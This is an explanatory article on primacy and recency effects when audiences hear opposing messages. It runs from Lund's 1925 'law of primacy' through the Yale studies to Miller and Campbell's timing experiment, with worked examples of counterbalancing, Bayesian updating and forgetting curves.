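# Speaking First or Last: Primacy and Recency Effects When Audiences Hear Opposing Messages

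## What an order effect is and how it is measured

An *order effect* is a change in an audience's final judgment caused only by which side spoke first. For example, a prosecutor tells a jury that the accused set fire to a warehouse, and a defence lawyer then blames old wiring. If some jurors would vote differently had the lawyers given the same speeches in the opposite order, that difference is an order effect.

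An order effect is a *primacy effect* if it favors the side heard first and a *recency effect* if it favors the side heard last. Psychologists have argued about which to expect since 1925, when Frederick Lund proposed a "law of primacy", and their experiments have produced primacy, recency and sometimes neither. In the encyclopedia article *Primacy/Recency Effects*, Smith asks whether it is better to speak first or second and answers "it depends". The question matters in practice because one side has to go first in a trial, in a candidates' debate, and in recent experiments where two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

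The timing of the messages and the judgment also matters. The *interval* is the time between the first message and the second, and the *delay* is the time between the second message and the judgment. If the prosecutor speaks on Monday, the defence lawyer on Wednesday, and the jury votes the following Monday, the interval is two days and the delay is five. Norman Miller and Donald Campbell varied both in a 1959 experiment, on the theory that forgetting determines which side gains.

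### The measure

The size of an order effect is one side's support when it speaks second minus its support when it speaks first. A positive number means recency, a negative number means primacy, and zero means that order made no difference.

Here is an invented example. Experimenters record the two warehouse speeches and play them to two large groups of mock jurors. In the group that hears the prosecution first, 40% vote guilty. In the group that hears the prosecution second, 55% do. The order effect is 55 − 40 = +15 percentage points, a recency effect. Starting from the defence gives the same answer: it wins 60% when it speaks second and 45% when it speaks first, and the difference is again 15. (The two calculations agree only because every juror must pick a side. If jurors may abstain, they can come apart, and the experimenters should settle in advance which one they will report.)

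Neither percentage is any use alone. Suppose a researcher has only ever watched trials in which the prosecutor opens, and knows that 40% of jurors vote guilty. The defence spoke last and won, which looks like recency. But that 40% fits all of these invented cases equally well:

| Guilty votes, prosecution first | Guilty votes, prosecution second | Order effect |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55% | +15 (recency) |
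| 40% | 40% | 0 |
| 40% | 30% | −10 (primacy) |

In the middle row, the defence simply has the better case. In the bottom row, its case is stronger still, and it wins despite speaking last. The 55% could likewise come from a strong prosecution, a favourable speaking position, or some of each. Verdicts from courts that always hear the parties in the same order therefore provide no evidence about the effect of order, however many verdicts there are.

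The remedy is *counterbalancing*, in which a randomly chosen half of the audience gets one order and the other half gets the reverse. The difference between the halves gives the order effect, and their average (47.5% in the invented trial) gives the prosecution's strength with position averaged out. *Evaluating Information Quality of Revised Patient Education Information on Colonoscopy* used this method to compare the researchers' rewritten information sheet for colonoscopy patients with a competing sheet, randomly assigning which one readers saw first. The same team later reported in *New Patient Education Video on Colonoscopy Preparation* that readers liked the revised sheet more when they saw it first. If everyone had read it first, the team would have credited the new wording with an advantage that came partly from its position.

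The mathematical model in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* uses two mirror-image messages of equal strength, so if the final opinion leans toward one side, the cause must be their order. Real speeches are not matched this way, so experiments need the second group.

Having the same people judge both orders would be neater, but they remember the case from the first time. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, tried something close to this in a pilot study. They showed students the same criminal cases twice, three weeks apart, with names and other surface details changed, and many students still recognised them.

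In that paper's main experiment, Wojciechowski and colleagues gave summaries of real Polish criminal cases to 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people with no legal background. Each summary had an incriminating half and an exonerating half, in one order or the other, and the readers rated the suspect's guilt. All four groups showed recency, rating guilt higher when the incriminating half came last. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.21 for lay readers, 0.14 for judges, 0.12 for prosecutors and 0.08 for attorneys.

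The differences between the groups in the list fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.073), so the data do not support the idea that legal training protects people from the order effect. The effect also varied with the case, and this variation differed between groups. Participants read their booklets at home, so nobody could check that they read the halves in the right order, although a supervised repeat with students also found the order effect. The whole design is also limited because a summary in two halves is more orderly than the arguments of two advocates and does not let either side respond to the other.

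An order effect is measured as the difference between two noisy percentages, so a precise estimate requires a large sample. With 100 jurors in each group, the invented 15-point effect would have a 95% confidence interval from about 1 point to about 29. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points, an experimenter needs nearly 1,600 jurors in each order. A small experiment that finds "no order effect" may have been too small to detect one.

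### A listener for whom order makes no difference

Calling an order effect an error requires a standard for what the audience should have done. Wojciechowski and colleagues note that most researchers take this standard from Bayesian probability theory, the usual account of how new evidence should change a degree of belief.

The theory is easiest to follow in odds. The odds of guilt are the probability of guilt divided by the probability of innocence, so a juror who thinks the two equally likely holds odds of 1 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule for changing them:

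new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the accused is guilty, divided by the probability of seeing it if the accused is innocent. A ratio of 4 multiplies the odds of guilt by 4, and a ratio of 1/4 divides them by 4.

Suppose a juror starts at odds of 1 to 1 that the defendant is guilty. The prosecution's item multiplies the odds by 4, making them 4 to 1, an 80% probability of guilt. The defence's item then divides them by 4, returning the juror to 1 to 1, or 50%. In the other order, the odds go first to 1 to 4 (20%) and then back to 1 to 1. The final odds are the same because 1 × 4 ÷ 4 equals 1 ÷ 4 × 4. Two groups of sound reasoners who hear the items in opposite orders will therefore differ halfway through but agree at the end, so only a difference at the end counts as an order effect.

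When the juror does not start at even odds, the same evidence can move opinion by different amounts in different positions without any order effect. Suppose the odds of guilt start at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. If the prosecution's item comes first, it raises the probability from 10% to about 31%, a gain of 21 points. If it comes second, after the defence has pushed the probability below 3%, it raises the probability only back to 10%, a gain of about 7 points. The first gain is three times as large, but there is no order effect because the juror ends at 10% either way. Comparing how far each speech shifted the audience is therefore the wrong way to test for an order effect.

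The simple multiplication requires the two items to be independent given the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* splits the likelihood of a body of evidence into separate terms only under that condition. But judgment can be order-free even when the items are not independent. Suppose two neighbours each place the accused at the warehouse, and each account alone would multiply the odds by 4, but one neighbour merely repeated what the other had said. Whichever account the juror hears first multiplies the odds by 4, and the second leaves them unchanged, so the combined effect is the same in either order.

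Some respectable ways of updating beliefs depend on order. The most likely one in a courtroom is to let each speech set a new probability of guilt. A juror who leaves the prosecutor's speech thinking "80%" and the defence lawyer's thinking "20%" finishes at whichever figure came last. This resembles Jeffrey's rule, a method for uncertain evidence that sets a proposition to a new probability instead of multiplying its odds. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell are usually cited for the point that the rule gives different results in different orders, and *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) includes an example where the second of two contradictory items completely overrides the first. Methods that work through likelihoods do not depend on order.

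Primacy can arise just as mechanically. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) models a person who holds a set of starting opinions and applies Bayes' rule to only some of them, selected according to the information received. The first message removes some opinions from the set before the second arrives, which typically produces a primacy effect.

An order effect doesn't always mean that the audience reasoned badly. In *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates*, Moreira and de Barros (2021) discuss an opinion poll of about 1,000 Americans. When the pollsters asked about Bill Clinton first, 53% called him honest and trustworthy. When they asked about Al Gore first, 59% said this of Clinton, while Gore's rating was lower when he came second. Moreira and de Barros explain this by treating an answer as a small experiment that people run on themselves. In their account, after thinking about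 one man, people revise their view of the other if they believe the two men's honesty is related.

In their model, *a* is the starting probability of a yes to the first question, *b* the same for the second, and *c* the probability of a yes to both. After the first question, the probability of a yes to the second becomes

((2*a* − 1)*c* + (1 − *a*)*b*) / (2*a*² − 2*a* + 1)

If the two answers are unrelated, *c* equals *a* × *b* and the expression reduces to *b*, so the second probability does not change. If they are strongly linked, with *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.5, the second probability rises from 50% to about 59%. This shows that probability theory does not rule out order effects. It is less clear that they are reasonable, since the respondent has learned nothing from outside and in effect counts an existing belief twice.

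A better justification for order effects is that order sometimes carries information. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) discusses a prosecutor whose weak argument for guilt makes a juror believe in guilt less. The juror knows that the prosecutor chose what to present, and may conclude that nothing stronger was available. Similarly, if the defence lawyer speaks second and ignores the prosecution's best point, the omission can suggest that the lawyer had no good answer to it. The same omission may mean very little if the lawyer speaks first and has not yet heard the point. A juror who notices this will rightly judge the same words differently depending on the order.

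One could defend the Bayesian account in general by counting the order of the evidence among the things the juror knows. Wojciechowski and colleagues object that this explains order effects only after the fact, because it doesn't predict when to expect recency, primacy or neither. Their objection seems right unless someone can say in advance what the order reveals, as with the unanswered point.

### Memory, arrangement and reply

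The terms primacy and recency came to persuasion from the study of memory, which has caused a good deal of confusion. Krugman (1965) traces them to the U-shaped curve of recall, in which people who learn a series of items remember the first and last ones best and the middle ones worst. The same person therefore shows both effects when recalling a list. Two opposed speeches have no middle item, and they can produce only one of the effects, because the audience cannot favour both sides.

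*Retention*, meaning how much of a message the audience can still recall or recognise, may well contribute to order effects, but an experimenter who tests only what jurors remember has not measured an order effect. In the persuasion research that Smith surveys, memory by itself was a poor predictor of who was persuaded. The difference between memory and opinion is clearer in work on first impressions. *Affect and Memory* cites several studies in which people's opinion of a person depended more on the traits they had heard first, while they best recalled the traits they had heard last.

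A lawyer deciding whether to call the strongest witness first or last is arranging one side's case, which doesn't change the order in which the two sides speak. In 1992 work described by Wojciechowski and colleagues, Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie found that jurors reached stronger and more confident conclusions when the evidence followed the order of a story. This finding is useful to a trial lawyer, but it has no bearing on which side should speak first.

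Order can also matter when arguments for and against are mixed. In an experiment in *Sequential information processing in persuasion*, readers saw the same arguments in different orders. Among readers who began with an argument against, attitudes were most favourable when the most sharply opposed argument in favour came next (4.43, compared with 3.92 for all readers who began with an argument against). The researchers think that a strong clash stops readers from interpreting the later argument in light of the earlier one. The effect was small, explaining only about 2% of the variation in attitudes.

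Recency is hardest to separate from the *reply advantage*, the gain a later speaker gets from answering the earlier one. In most real disputes, whoever speaks last has heard the opponent's whole case and can rebut it, concede the harmless points and spend the remaining time on what matters most. This helps the last speaker even if the audience has no bias towards what it heard last. Even a perfectly Bayesian jury would respond to a good rebuttal, because a speech that includes one contains different evidence from a speech that doesn't.

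To separate the order effect from the advantage of replying, experimenters can use speeches written without knowledge of the other side's. Suppose, in another invented case, that live advocates produce a gap of 15 points in favour of the second speaker. The experimenters then repeat the contest with speeches that each side wrote in advance without seeing the other's, and present them in both orders. The gap shrinks to 4 points. Those 4 points are the order effect, and the other 11 are roughly the advantage of being able to reply.

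"Roughly" is needed because live speakers adjust to each other, whether they speak first or second. An advocate who knows that an opponent will follow can answer the expected objections early, which takes time and may draw attention to them. So when live speakers swap places, both speeches change. Counterbalancing guards against one side being stronger, but it doesn't correct for these changes.

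## The law of primacy and the Yale experiments, 1925 to 1957

### Lund's experiment

In an experiment published in 1925, Frederick Lund avoided the trouble with live speakers by writing out an argument for and an argument against each of three propositions.

Murphy and Murphy describe Lund's experiment in *Social Attitudes and Their Measurement*, a 1931 textbook chapter. One of Lund's propositions was about whether all men should have equal political rights. Six groups of 20 students read the arguments, three groups starting with the affirmative side and three with the negative. The students rated their belief before reading, after the first argument, and after the second, on a scale from −10 (disbelief that allowed no doubt) through 0 (complete uncertainty) to +10 (belief that allowed no doubt).

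Murphy and Murphy give the averages on one proposition for a group that read the affirmative argument first:

| Stage | Average belief | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | +0.5 | 53% |
| After the affirmative argument | +6.8 | 84% |
| After the negative argument | +3.3 | 67% |

(The last column is only an illustration. It treats −10 as 0% and +10 as 100%, although Lund asked for degrees of belief and not for probabilities.)

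The group started almost exactly in the middle of the scale, so two equally strong arguments should have brought it back there, but it finished 2.8 points higher. The limits of the scale do not explain this, because the second argument had more room to move the students than the first. The first moved them up 6.3 of a possible 9.5 points, and the second moved them down 3.5 of a possible 17, approximately. The first argument multiplied the odds students gave the proposition of being true by about 4.8, and the second divided them by about 2.6.

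A primacy effect could explain these figures, but so could a stronger affirmative argument. Murphy and Murphy give no averages for the groups that read the negative argument first, so the 2.8 points cannot be taken as the size of Lund's order effect. They do report that, across all the data, the argument students read first influenced them much more than the one they read second, and they found the results surprisingly strong.

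Lund inferred a "law of primacy in persuasion" from this. Lawson's (1968) review of the research for lawyers, *Order of Presentation as a Factor in Jury Persuasion*, gives the usual formulation that, if all else is equal, the side of a controversial issue that goes first will change opinion more than the side that goes last. Lund's evidence, from 120 students and three propositions, was thin support for so broad a claim. The formulation makes no exception for subject, audience or timing, so primacy can fail only when all else is not equal. Almost any contrary result could be explained away on those grounds unless someone specifies in advance which things have to be equal.

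### Cromwell's contrary result

Psychologists generally accepted the law of primacy until 1950, when Harvey Cromwell reported that the second of two opposed speeches had more effect on the audience. Lund's students had read their arguments, while Cromwell's audiences listened to theirs, which might explain the different results. If so, primacy depends on the medium, and the law needs amending.

Carl Hovland, who had run experiments on persuasion for the US War Department during the Second World War, continued this work with a group at Yale. In 1953 he, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley reviewed the evidence on order effects. Cohen (1964) reports in *The Communication* that they concluded that neither primacy nor recency appeared consistently, and urged researchers to look for what made the results differ. Order might change how much attention a message got, how well the audience learned it,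 or how readily they accepted it. The three also wondered about special circumstances, such as a teacher addressing his own students.

Hovland's group published its experiments in *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion* (1957), the first volume of *Yale studies in attitude and communication*. The contributors repeated older studies and ran new ones to find out when primacy and recency effects occur. Arthur Cohen's 1964 summary of the book is an insider's account, since he wrote one of the chapters. It gives the direction of results more often than their size.

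### Hovland and Mandell repeat the experiment

Hovland and Wallace Mandell presented people with both sides of an issue, one after the other. Half heard the "pro" side first and half heard the "anti" side first. Everyone filled in an opinion questionnaire after each message. A few groups showed primacy, as Lund's had, but most showed recency.

Hovland and Mandell could only speculate about why Lund had found something different. One suggestion was that his students had a stronger motive to learn the first argument. This might be true of students in a class, who could easily take whatever came first as the lesson. If so, primacy should vanish when the audience has no reason to study the material. But a student who is keen to learn the first argument should also be keen to learn the second, unless something reduces the motive halfway through. Cohen also concludes that going first makes a statement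 easier to believe but no easier to remember, which counts against the explanation.

The teacher's position is a more promising explanation, and some of Lund's other data fit it. Murphy and Murphy report that Lund asked 35 students why they held each of a series of beliefs and collected about a thousand reasons. "Teaching and training" accounted for 317 of them and "personal reasoning" for 92. When he asked the students what should determine an opinion, they put personal reasoning first and teaching and training fifth. So students relied on their teachers far more than they thought proper. But in Lund's experiment, by Cohen's account, the same instructor supplied both sides. Deference to a teacher favours the first argument only if students take it to be the teacher's real view and the second to be a formality. If so, primacy should vanish when a stranger hands out the texts, or when the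 teacher says beforehand that both sides are coming. An experimenter could test this by having a teacher give the texts to half the students and a stranger give them to the rest.

Hovland and Mandell's other suggestion was that Lund's students had become committed to the opinion they wrote down after the first argument. This cannot be right as it stands, because Hovland and Mandell's own subjects also recorded an opinion halfway through, and most of those groups showed recency. If commitment explains Lund's result, his students' ratings must have committed them more strongly than an ordinary questionnaire would.

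### Commitment in public and in private

Hovland, Enid Campbell (not the Donald Campbell of the 1959 experiment) and Timothy Brock tested whether stating an opinion publicly would give the first side an advantage. They presented one side of a controversial issue without mentioning that the other side would follow. They then asked half of their subjects to write down their opinions for publication and the other half to write them anonymously. All the subjects then received the opposing side and gave their opinions again.

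The second message changed fewer minds among people who had written their opinions for publication, but writing an opinion anonymously did not weaken the message's effect. Hovland, Campbell and Brock attributed this to the rewards of social approval. They argued that people who have stated an opinion publicly stick to it because they believe others will think them inconsistent or dishonest if they change their minds.

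This explanation gives the volume's clearest prediction of when primacy should vanish, which is whenever nobody else will see the first opinion. The prediction held in the anonymous half of the experiment. The explanation also covers Lund's result, but only if his students thought of their ratings as public, perhaps because they were handing them to their own instructor.

As Cohen describes the experiment, it compared two levels of publicity, not two orders. The conclusion that the first side would gain in either order is therefore an inference, which assumes that public commitment protects whichever side people hear first. The subjects also did not know that a second message was coming. Someone who posts an opinion after reading one newspaper article is in the same position, but a juror knows from the start that the defence will speak and has good reason to keep quiet until then.

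The idea that people hold on to an opinion once they have stated it predates the Yale work. Murphy and Murphy describe an unpublished 1930 experiment in which S. S. Sargent had students rate their feelings about 50 words, such as "war" and "politician", and rate them again four weeks later. Immediately afterwards, they wrote down what each word meant to them and then gave a considered third rating. The third rating differed from the second by only about two-thirds as much as the second had differed from the first. Murphy and Murphy thought it natural to cling to an opinion one has just expressed, "if only in self-defence".

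Sargent's result is weaker evidence than it looks because four weeks had passed before the second rating and almost no time before the third, and nobody gave the students any new argument in between. The Yale experiment is better controlled because both groups stated their opinions at the same point, heard the same opposing message, and differed only in who would read what they had written. In 2026, experimenters were still studying whether a private interim answer can affect the final judgment, using messages about homeopathy.

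### Luchins's character sketches

Abraham Luchins found strong primacy without any commitment from his readers. He wrote two blocks of information about a person they didn't know, one portraying the person as an introvert and the other as an extrovert. Half the readers got the introverted block first, and half got the extroverted block first. They then picked adjectives to fit the person, wrote a short description, and predicted the person's later behavior. The first block influenced readers' impressions of the person's main characteristics considerably more than the second did.

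The most likely explanation is that readers treat the two blocks as a single description of one person. If the first block shows someone chatting to strangers in a shop, readers may conclude that the person is sociable and attribute a later scene of solitude to tiredness or a bad day. If so, the primacy effect should weaken when readers are wary of first impressions, or when something separates the two blocks.

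Luchins warned one group that first impressions can be wrong before they read anything, and warned a second group between the two blocks. A third group got no warning but did arithmetic between the blocks. In all three groups, the second block now outweighed the first. This recency effect was strongest in the group warned early, weaker in the group warned later, and weakest in the arithmetic group.

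Primacy disappeared where the explanation predicted, but recency replaced it. If readers had merely stopped interpreting the second block in the light of the first, they should have given the two blocks equal weight, and there should have been no order effect. Recency in the warned groups is easy to explain, because telling people that first impressions mislead comes close to telling them to distrust the first block. The arithmetic gave no such hint, so recency in that group needs a separate cause. The obvious one is that readers had begun to forget the first block while they did their sums.

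It is doubtful that much of this applies to rival speakers. Luchins's readers got contradictory information from a single source, which gave them a reason to reconcile it. An audience expects opposing advocates to contradict each other, so it has no need to reconcile their speeches. The portrait explanation therefore predicts little primacy between opponents, which is consistent with the results from most of Hovland and Mandell's groups. It may also help explain the primacy Lund found, since his students received both sides from one instructor. But Lund's experiment and Hovland and Mandell's differed in too many ways for this to be more than a guess, and a proper test would change only the number of speakers.

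Primacy of Luchins's kind also seems to wear off with repetition. Norman Anderson and A. A. Barrios found in 1961 that people who judged a long series of descriptions, made up of good and bad adjectives, showed striking primacy at first and less of it as the series went on. Cohen lists their possible explanations. The subjects may have become better at taking in a description as a whole, the pattern of adjectives in the later sets may have prompted them to consider every word, or they may have lost interest. If the cause is skill, an experienced judge should be less prone to primacy than a first-time juror, but if it is boredom, experience is not much of a safeguard.

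### Letting the audience hear the objections early

Luchins's warning weakened the first message's influence, but Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis showed in 1953 that a first speaker can strengthen it. They gave people a talk arguing that Russia would be unable to produce atomic bombs for many years. One version contained only supporting arguments, and the other also included some objections. A week later, half of each group heard a counter-argument that expanded on those objections and added new material.

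The one-sided and two-sided versions worked equally well among people who heard no counter-argument. Among those who did hear it, people given the two-sided version held on to their opinion better. Lumsdaine and Janis always put the counter-argument second, so they did not measure an order effect. But their result matters for experiments that do, because if one kind of first message keeps its effect after an opponent's speech and another kind does not, primacy can appear with one text and recency with another. Experimenters who compare only positions will then get conflicting results.

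Hovland, Janis and Kelley thought that the two-sided talk prepared listeners for later objections. Cohen reports another possibility, based on Leon Festinger's point about the influence of social groups. A talk that presents a question as controversial may lead friends to argue about it, and a week is long enough for them to settle on a shared view that helps them resist the counter-argument. Only the first explanation predicts that the talk would also protect listeners who hear the counter-argument immediately, before they have discussed the question with anyone.

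### Needs and earlier messages

In Cohen's own chapter, the two messages were on the same side. One was an alarming account of the problems with college grading, and the other presented grading "on the curve", which sets marks by a student's rank in the class, as the solution. Some students got the alarm first, and others got the solution first. Cohen measured their attitudes to grading on the curve beforehand, immediately afterwards, and three months later. The solution persuaded students more when it followed the alarm.

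Cohen attributes the result to attention. Students who hear the solution first don't yet see what it is for, and by the time they hear the alarming message, they have lost much of it. Because both messages support the same conclusion, this is a matter of arrangement, not an order effect. But the reasoning also applies to opponents. If the first speaker persuades the audience that there is a crisis, a rival who follows with a cheaper remedy speaks to people who now want one. If Cohen is right, the advantage should disappear when the audience was already worried before anyone spoke.

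The effect of order should also be smaller for people who pay attention to information whether or not they can see a use for it. Hovland reached a similar conclusion in 1957, which Krugman quotes: order has more influence on the opinions of people with little desire to understand than on those of people with strong "cognitive needs". Krugman, who was writing about advertising, took this to mean that order matters most when the material is unimportant to the audience, and he compared such material with the nonsense syllables that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used to study memory. His interpretation stretches the finding somewhat, because the sentence he quotes is about differences between listeners, and a curious person may well follow a trivial argument closely.

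William McGuire's chapter dealt with a series of messages from one communicator, some welcome to the listeners and some unwelcome. Listeners agreed more when the welcome messages came first. In his view, hearing agreeable messages first teaches listeners that the speaker is worth attending to, so they are still paying attention when the disagreeable ones arrive, whereas listeners who start with disagreeable messages stop paying attention before they reach the agreeable ones.

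According to this explanation, the audience gets into the habit of listening to a particular speaker, so the effect should disappear when the speaker changes, and a pleasant opening by one advocate should not help the other. McGuire's result also depends on content, which Lund's law does not allow for. Putting a welcome message first helps because it makes the audience more willing to listen to what follows, whereas putting an unwelcome message first does harm. To use this effect, a speaker would have to know the audience's tastes.

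Janis and Rosalind Feierabend came closer to testing opposing messages, because their pamphlet on civil defence contained both sides. Readers who saw the arguments for civil defence first were more willing to volunteer than readers who saw the arguments against it first. This was a primacy effect for the favourable side, within a single document. Janis and Feierabend reasoned that early favourable arguments incline people to agree, and that mild objections later are not enough to reverse the inclination. Readers who see the objections first have not yet formed that inclination.

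The explanation implies that primacy should vanish when the objections are strong or readers already have them in mind. Cohen includes a version of this limit in his summary, recommending the order only when the communicator is authoritative and the objections are not already prominent. Few real disputes meet those conditions, because an opponent with a turn to speak will choose the most damaging objections available, whereas the authority that writes a pamphlet chooses which objections to print and how forcefully to put them.

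### A list of conditions

The volume's findings did not support a general law of primacy. According to Cohen, Hovland's first conclusion was that the side presented first does not necessarily have the advantage when different communicators present the two sides. The effect of order depends on the circumstances. Public commitment strengthens the first side, while a warning about first impressions, or another task between the messages, strengthens the second. The listener's needs and earlier experience of the speaker can strengthen either side, depending on what the messages contain.

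Cohen thought that acceptance mattered most. In his account, one side of an argument is persuasive when we have not heard the other, and we then listen to the second side more critically. This is plausible, but it implies that primacy should appear in every experiment, since the second message always reaches people who have already heard the first. Most of Hovland and Mandell's groups showed no primacy. The account fits better if we add that people who know from the outset that there are two sides may listen critically to both, which should shrink or remove the first speaker's advantage. The subjects of Hovland, Campbell and Brock did not know there would be a second side, and public commitment held them to the first.

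Lawson's review shows that the matter was still unsettled in 1968. In his abstract, Lawson accepted that primacy occurs "only under certain conditions", but he also asked why the first of two equally persuasive messages wins under *most* conditions. He went on to ask whether courtrooms meet the right conditions. The Yale repeat of Lund's experiment does not support the claim that the first message wins under most conditions.

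The list also doesn't help when two of its entries conflict. For example, a judge might warn jurors against first impressions, and the jurors might then have to announce a provisional verdict before the defence has spoken. The warning should favour the defence and the announcement should favour the prosecution, but the volume doesn't establish which is stronger. Rosnow, Holz and Levin took up this problem nine years later in *Differential Effects of Complementary and Competing Variables in Primacy-Recency* (1966). They judged that attempts to bring several variables under one theory had not fully succeeded, and they proposed their own scheme, which assumes that some variables are better than others at producing primacy or recency.

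Most of the early experiments did not vary timing. They presented the second message immediately after the first and gave the final questionnaire immediately after the second.

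## Miller and Campbell's timing experiment and its retests, 1959 to 1968

Miller and Campbell reported their timing experiment in *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion as a Function of the Timing of Speeches and Measurements* (1959). They expected the effect of a speech to fade much as a memory does, which puts the earlier speaker at a disadvantage. This idea could not explain why Lund and the Yale group disagreed, since most of those experiments used the same timing. But an advocate could use it to predict how timing affects whether it is better to speak first or last, a question that Hovland's conditions for primacy left open.

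### How fading produces recency

The theory starts from research on memory. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus reported 833 hours of experiments on himself. As Kahana (2022) summarises the result, people forget new material very quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Kahana gives the formula

retention = *a* × *t*^(−*b*)

where *t* is the time since learning, *a* sets the overall level and *b* sets how fast forgetting goes. If *b* is 0.2, for example, every doubling of the time costs about 13% of whatever was left. Someone who still knows 50% of a list after one day knows about 44% after two days and 38% after four.

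Miller and Campbell applied the idea to opinions. Each speech pushes the audience towards its own side, the push weakens with time, and the final judgment reflects the difference between what is left of each push. They numbered four combinations of interval and delay:

| Condition | Interval | Delay | An everyday case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | A jury votes as soon as both lawyers have spoken |
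| 2 | none | one week | Two candidates debate a week before an election |
| 3 | one week | none | Rivals hold rallies a week apart, and people vote straight after the later one |
| 4 | one week | one week | Rivals hold rallies a week apart, and people vote a week after the later one |

Let *f*(*t*) be the share of a push that remains after *t* weeks, so that *f*(0) is 1. When the audience gives its judgment, the age of the later speech is the delay, and the age of the earlier speech is the delay plus the interval. If the two speeches are equally strong, the audience therefore leans towards the last speaker by

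*f*(delay) − *f*(delay + interval)

Suppose that a push halves every week. Then half of it is left after one week and a quarter after two, and the formula gives these values:

| Condition | Left of the later speech | Left of the earlier speech | Lean towards the last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

(An order effect measured between two groups is twice the lean, because one group leans that far towards one side and the other group leans equally far towards the opposite side. The doubling doesn't change any ranking.)

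In conditions 1 and 2, both speeches are equally old when the audience judges them, so their effects cancel out. In condition 3, the second speech is fresh and the first has lost half its force. The same is true in condition 4 when the second speech ends, but both then fade for another week and the gap between them shrinks. This ranking gives five testable predictions. Recency should be greater in condition 3 than in conditions 1, 2 and 4, and greater in condition 4 than in conditions 1 and 2.

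Halving every week keeps the sums simple, but it means forgetting at a constant rate, which Kahana contrasts with the Ebbinghaus curve. A curve of the Ebbinghaus type gives somewhat different answers. If each speech lasts an hour and the share left after *t* hours is (1 + *t*)^(−0.2), the leans for conditions 1 to 4 are 0.13, 0.00, 0.64 and 0.05. (Adding 1 keeps the formula finite at the moment the speech ends.)

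Condition 1 now shows a little recency, because the effect of the first speech fades for an hour while the second speaker talks, and fading is fastest in the first hour. Condition 4 now shows almost none, because after a week both speeches are on the flat part of the curve, where another week makes little difference. The prediction of more recency in condition 4 than in condition 1 therefore holds only if people forget very little in the first hour. The other four predictions hold with either curve.

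### Why fading alone never favours the first speaker

The formula cannot produce a negative number, because the earlier speech is always at least as old as the later one and a persuasive effect that only fades cannot grow with age. Two equally persuasive speeches whose effects only fade can therefore produce recency or no order effect, but not primacy.

This remains true if the speeches are unequal. Let side A's speech have strength *a* and side B's have strength *b*, and write *d* for the delay and *i* for the interval. The audience's final lean towards A is

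- *a* × *f*(*d* + *i*) − *b* × *f*(*d*) if A speaks first
- *a* × *f*(*d*) − *b* × *f*(*d* + *i*) if A speaks second.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the order effect:

(*a* + *b*) × (*f*(*d*) − *f*(*d* + *i*))

which again cannot fall below zero as long as each speech pushes towards its own side.

The speeches can also fade from memory at different speeds. Suppose A tells a memorable story and B reads out forgettable statistics. If A speaks first and the audience votes a week later, A will be ahead, which may well look like primacy. But A would have been at least as far ahead after speaking second. Counterbalancing the order shows that the advantage comes from the story, not its position.

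To get primacy, then, the model needs a further assumption, which is that being heard first does something for a speech that being heard second does not. According to Smith in *Primacy/Recency Effects*, the 1959 hypothesis was that the first message interferes with how the audience processes the second when one follows straight after the other. A simple way to put this into the model is to give the first speech a head start, for example by letting it push with strength 1.2 against the second speech's 1. With effects halving every week, the leans for conditions 1 to 4 become −0.2, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. (This generously allows the head start to survive a week's interval. If interference requires the speeches to be back to back, conditions 3 and 4 go back to 0.5 and 0.25.)

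This version does predict primacy. Interference happens while people are listening, so its effect should be greatest in condition 1, when the audience judges at once, and should fall by half after a week.

### The vaporizer trial

Miller and Campbell tested the theory with the transcript of a real lawsuit, in which a plaintiff sought damages over a defective vaporizer. According to LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*, they edited the transcript to put everything supporting the plaintiff in one long block and everything supporting the defendant in another. Under each of the four timings, some listeners heard the plaintiff's block first and others heard the defendant's first.

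The experimenters used fixed, edited texts, so neither side could adapt its speech to going first or second. But the lawyers in the original trial knew each other's cases, so some of the defence material may have made more sense to people who had already heard the plaintiff. That would have given the defence a small advantage when it went second.

In condition 1, with no interval and no delay, order made no difference to opinion (0.06, where a positive score means recency). The first side gained in condition 2, with a delay only (−2.11), and the last side gained in condition 3, with an interval only (1.67). In condition 4, with both, order again made practically no difference (−0.11).

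After rounding, all four scores are multiples of 1/18 (1/18, −38/18, 30/18 and −2/18), which would be expected if each were the difference between the average opinions of two groups of 18 people who answered in whole numbers. If so, there were eight groups and 144 listeners, and the standard error of each score is one third of the standard deviation of individual opinions. If that standard deviation were 2 points, which is only a guess, each score would have a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way. The primacy in condition 2 and the recency in condition 3 would then exceed the margin of error, but not by much.

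Putting a week between the speeches moved the score towards recency by 1.61 points when the judgment was immediate (from 0.06 to 1.67) and by 2.00 points when it came a week later (from −2.11 to −0.11). Delaying the judgment by a week moved the score towards primacy by 2.17 points when the speeches ran back to back and by 1.78 points when a week separated them. The interval between speeches thus helped the last speaker by a roughly fixed amount, and the delay before judgment helped the first speaker by a similar amount.

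Fading explains the gain from an interval and why a delay reduced the recency in condition 3, but not why a delay created primacy where there had been no order effect. The first message's head start from interference does not explain this either, because it predicts the strongest primacy in condition 1, where Miller and Campbell found none.

Combining the two comes closer. If the Ebbinghaus-type curve is applied to hour-long speeches and the first speech gets a 15% head start, the leans for conditions 1 to 4 are 0.00, −0.05, 0.59 and 0.00, the same pattern of signs as in the vaporizer trial. In condition 1, the first speech's head start and its extra hour of fading happen to cancel out. During the following week, the newer speech fades faster than the older one, so primacy emerges. Memory researchers call this Jost's law, after Adolf Jost, who proposed in 1897 that of two equally strong associations,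 the older one weakens more slowly.

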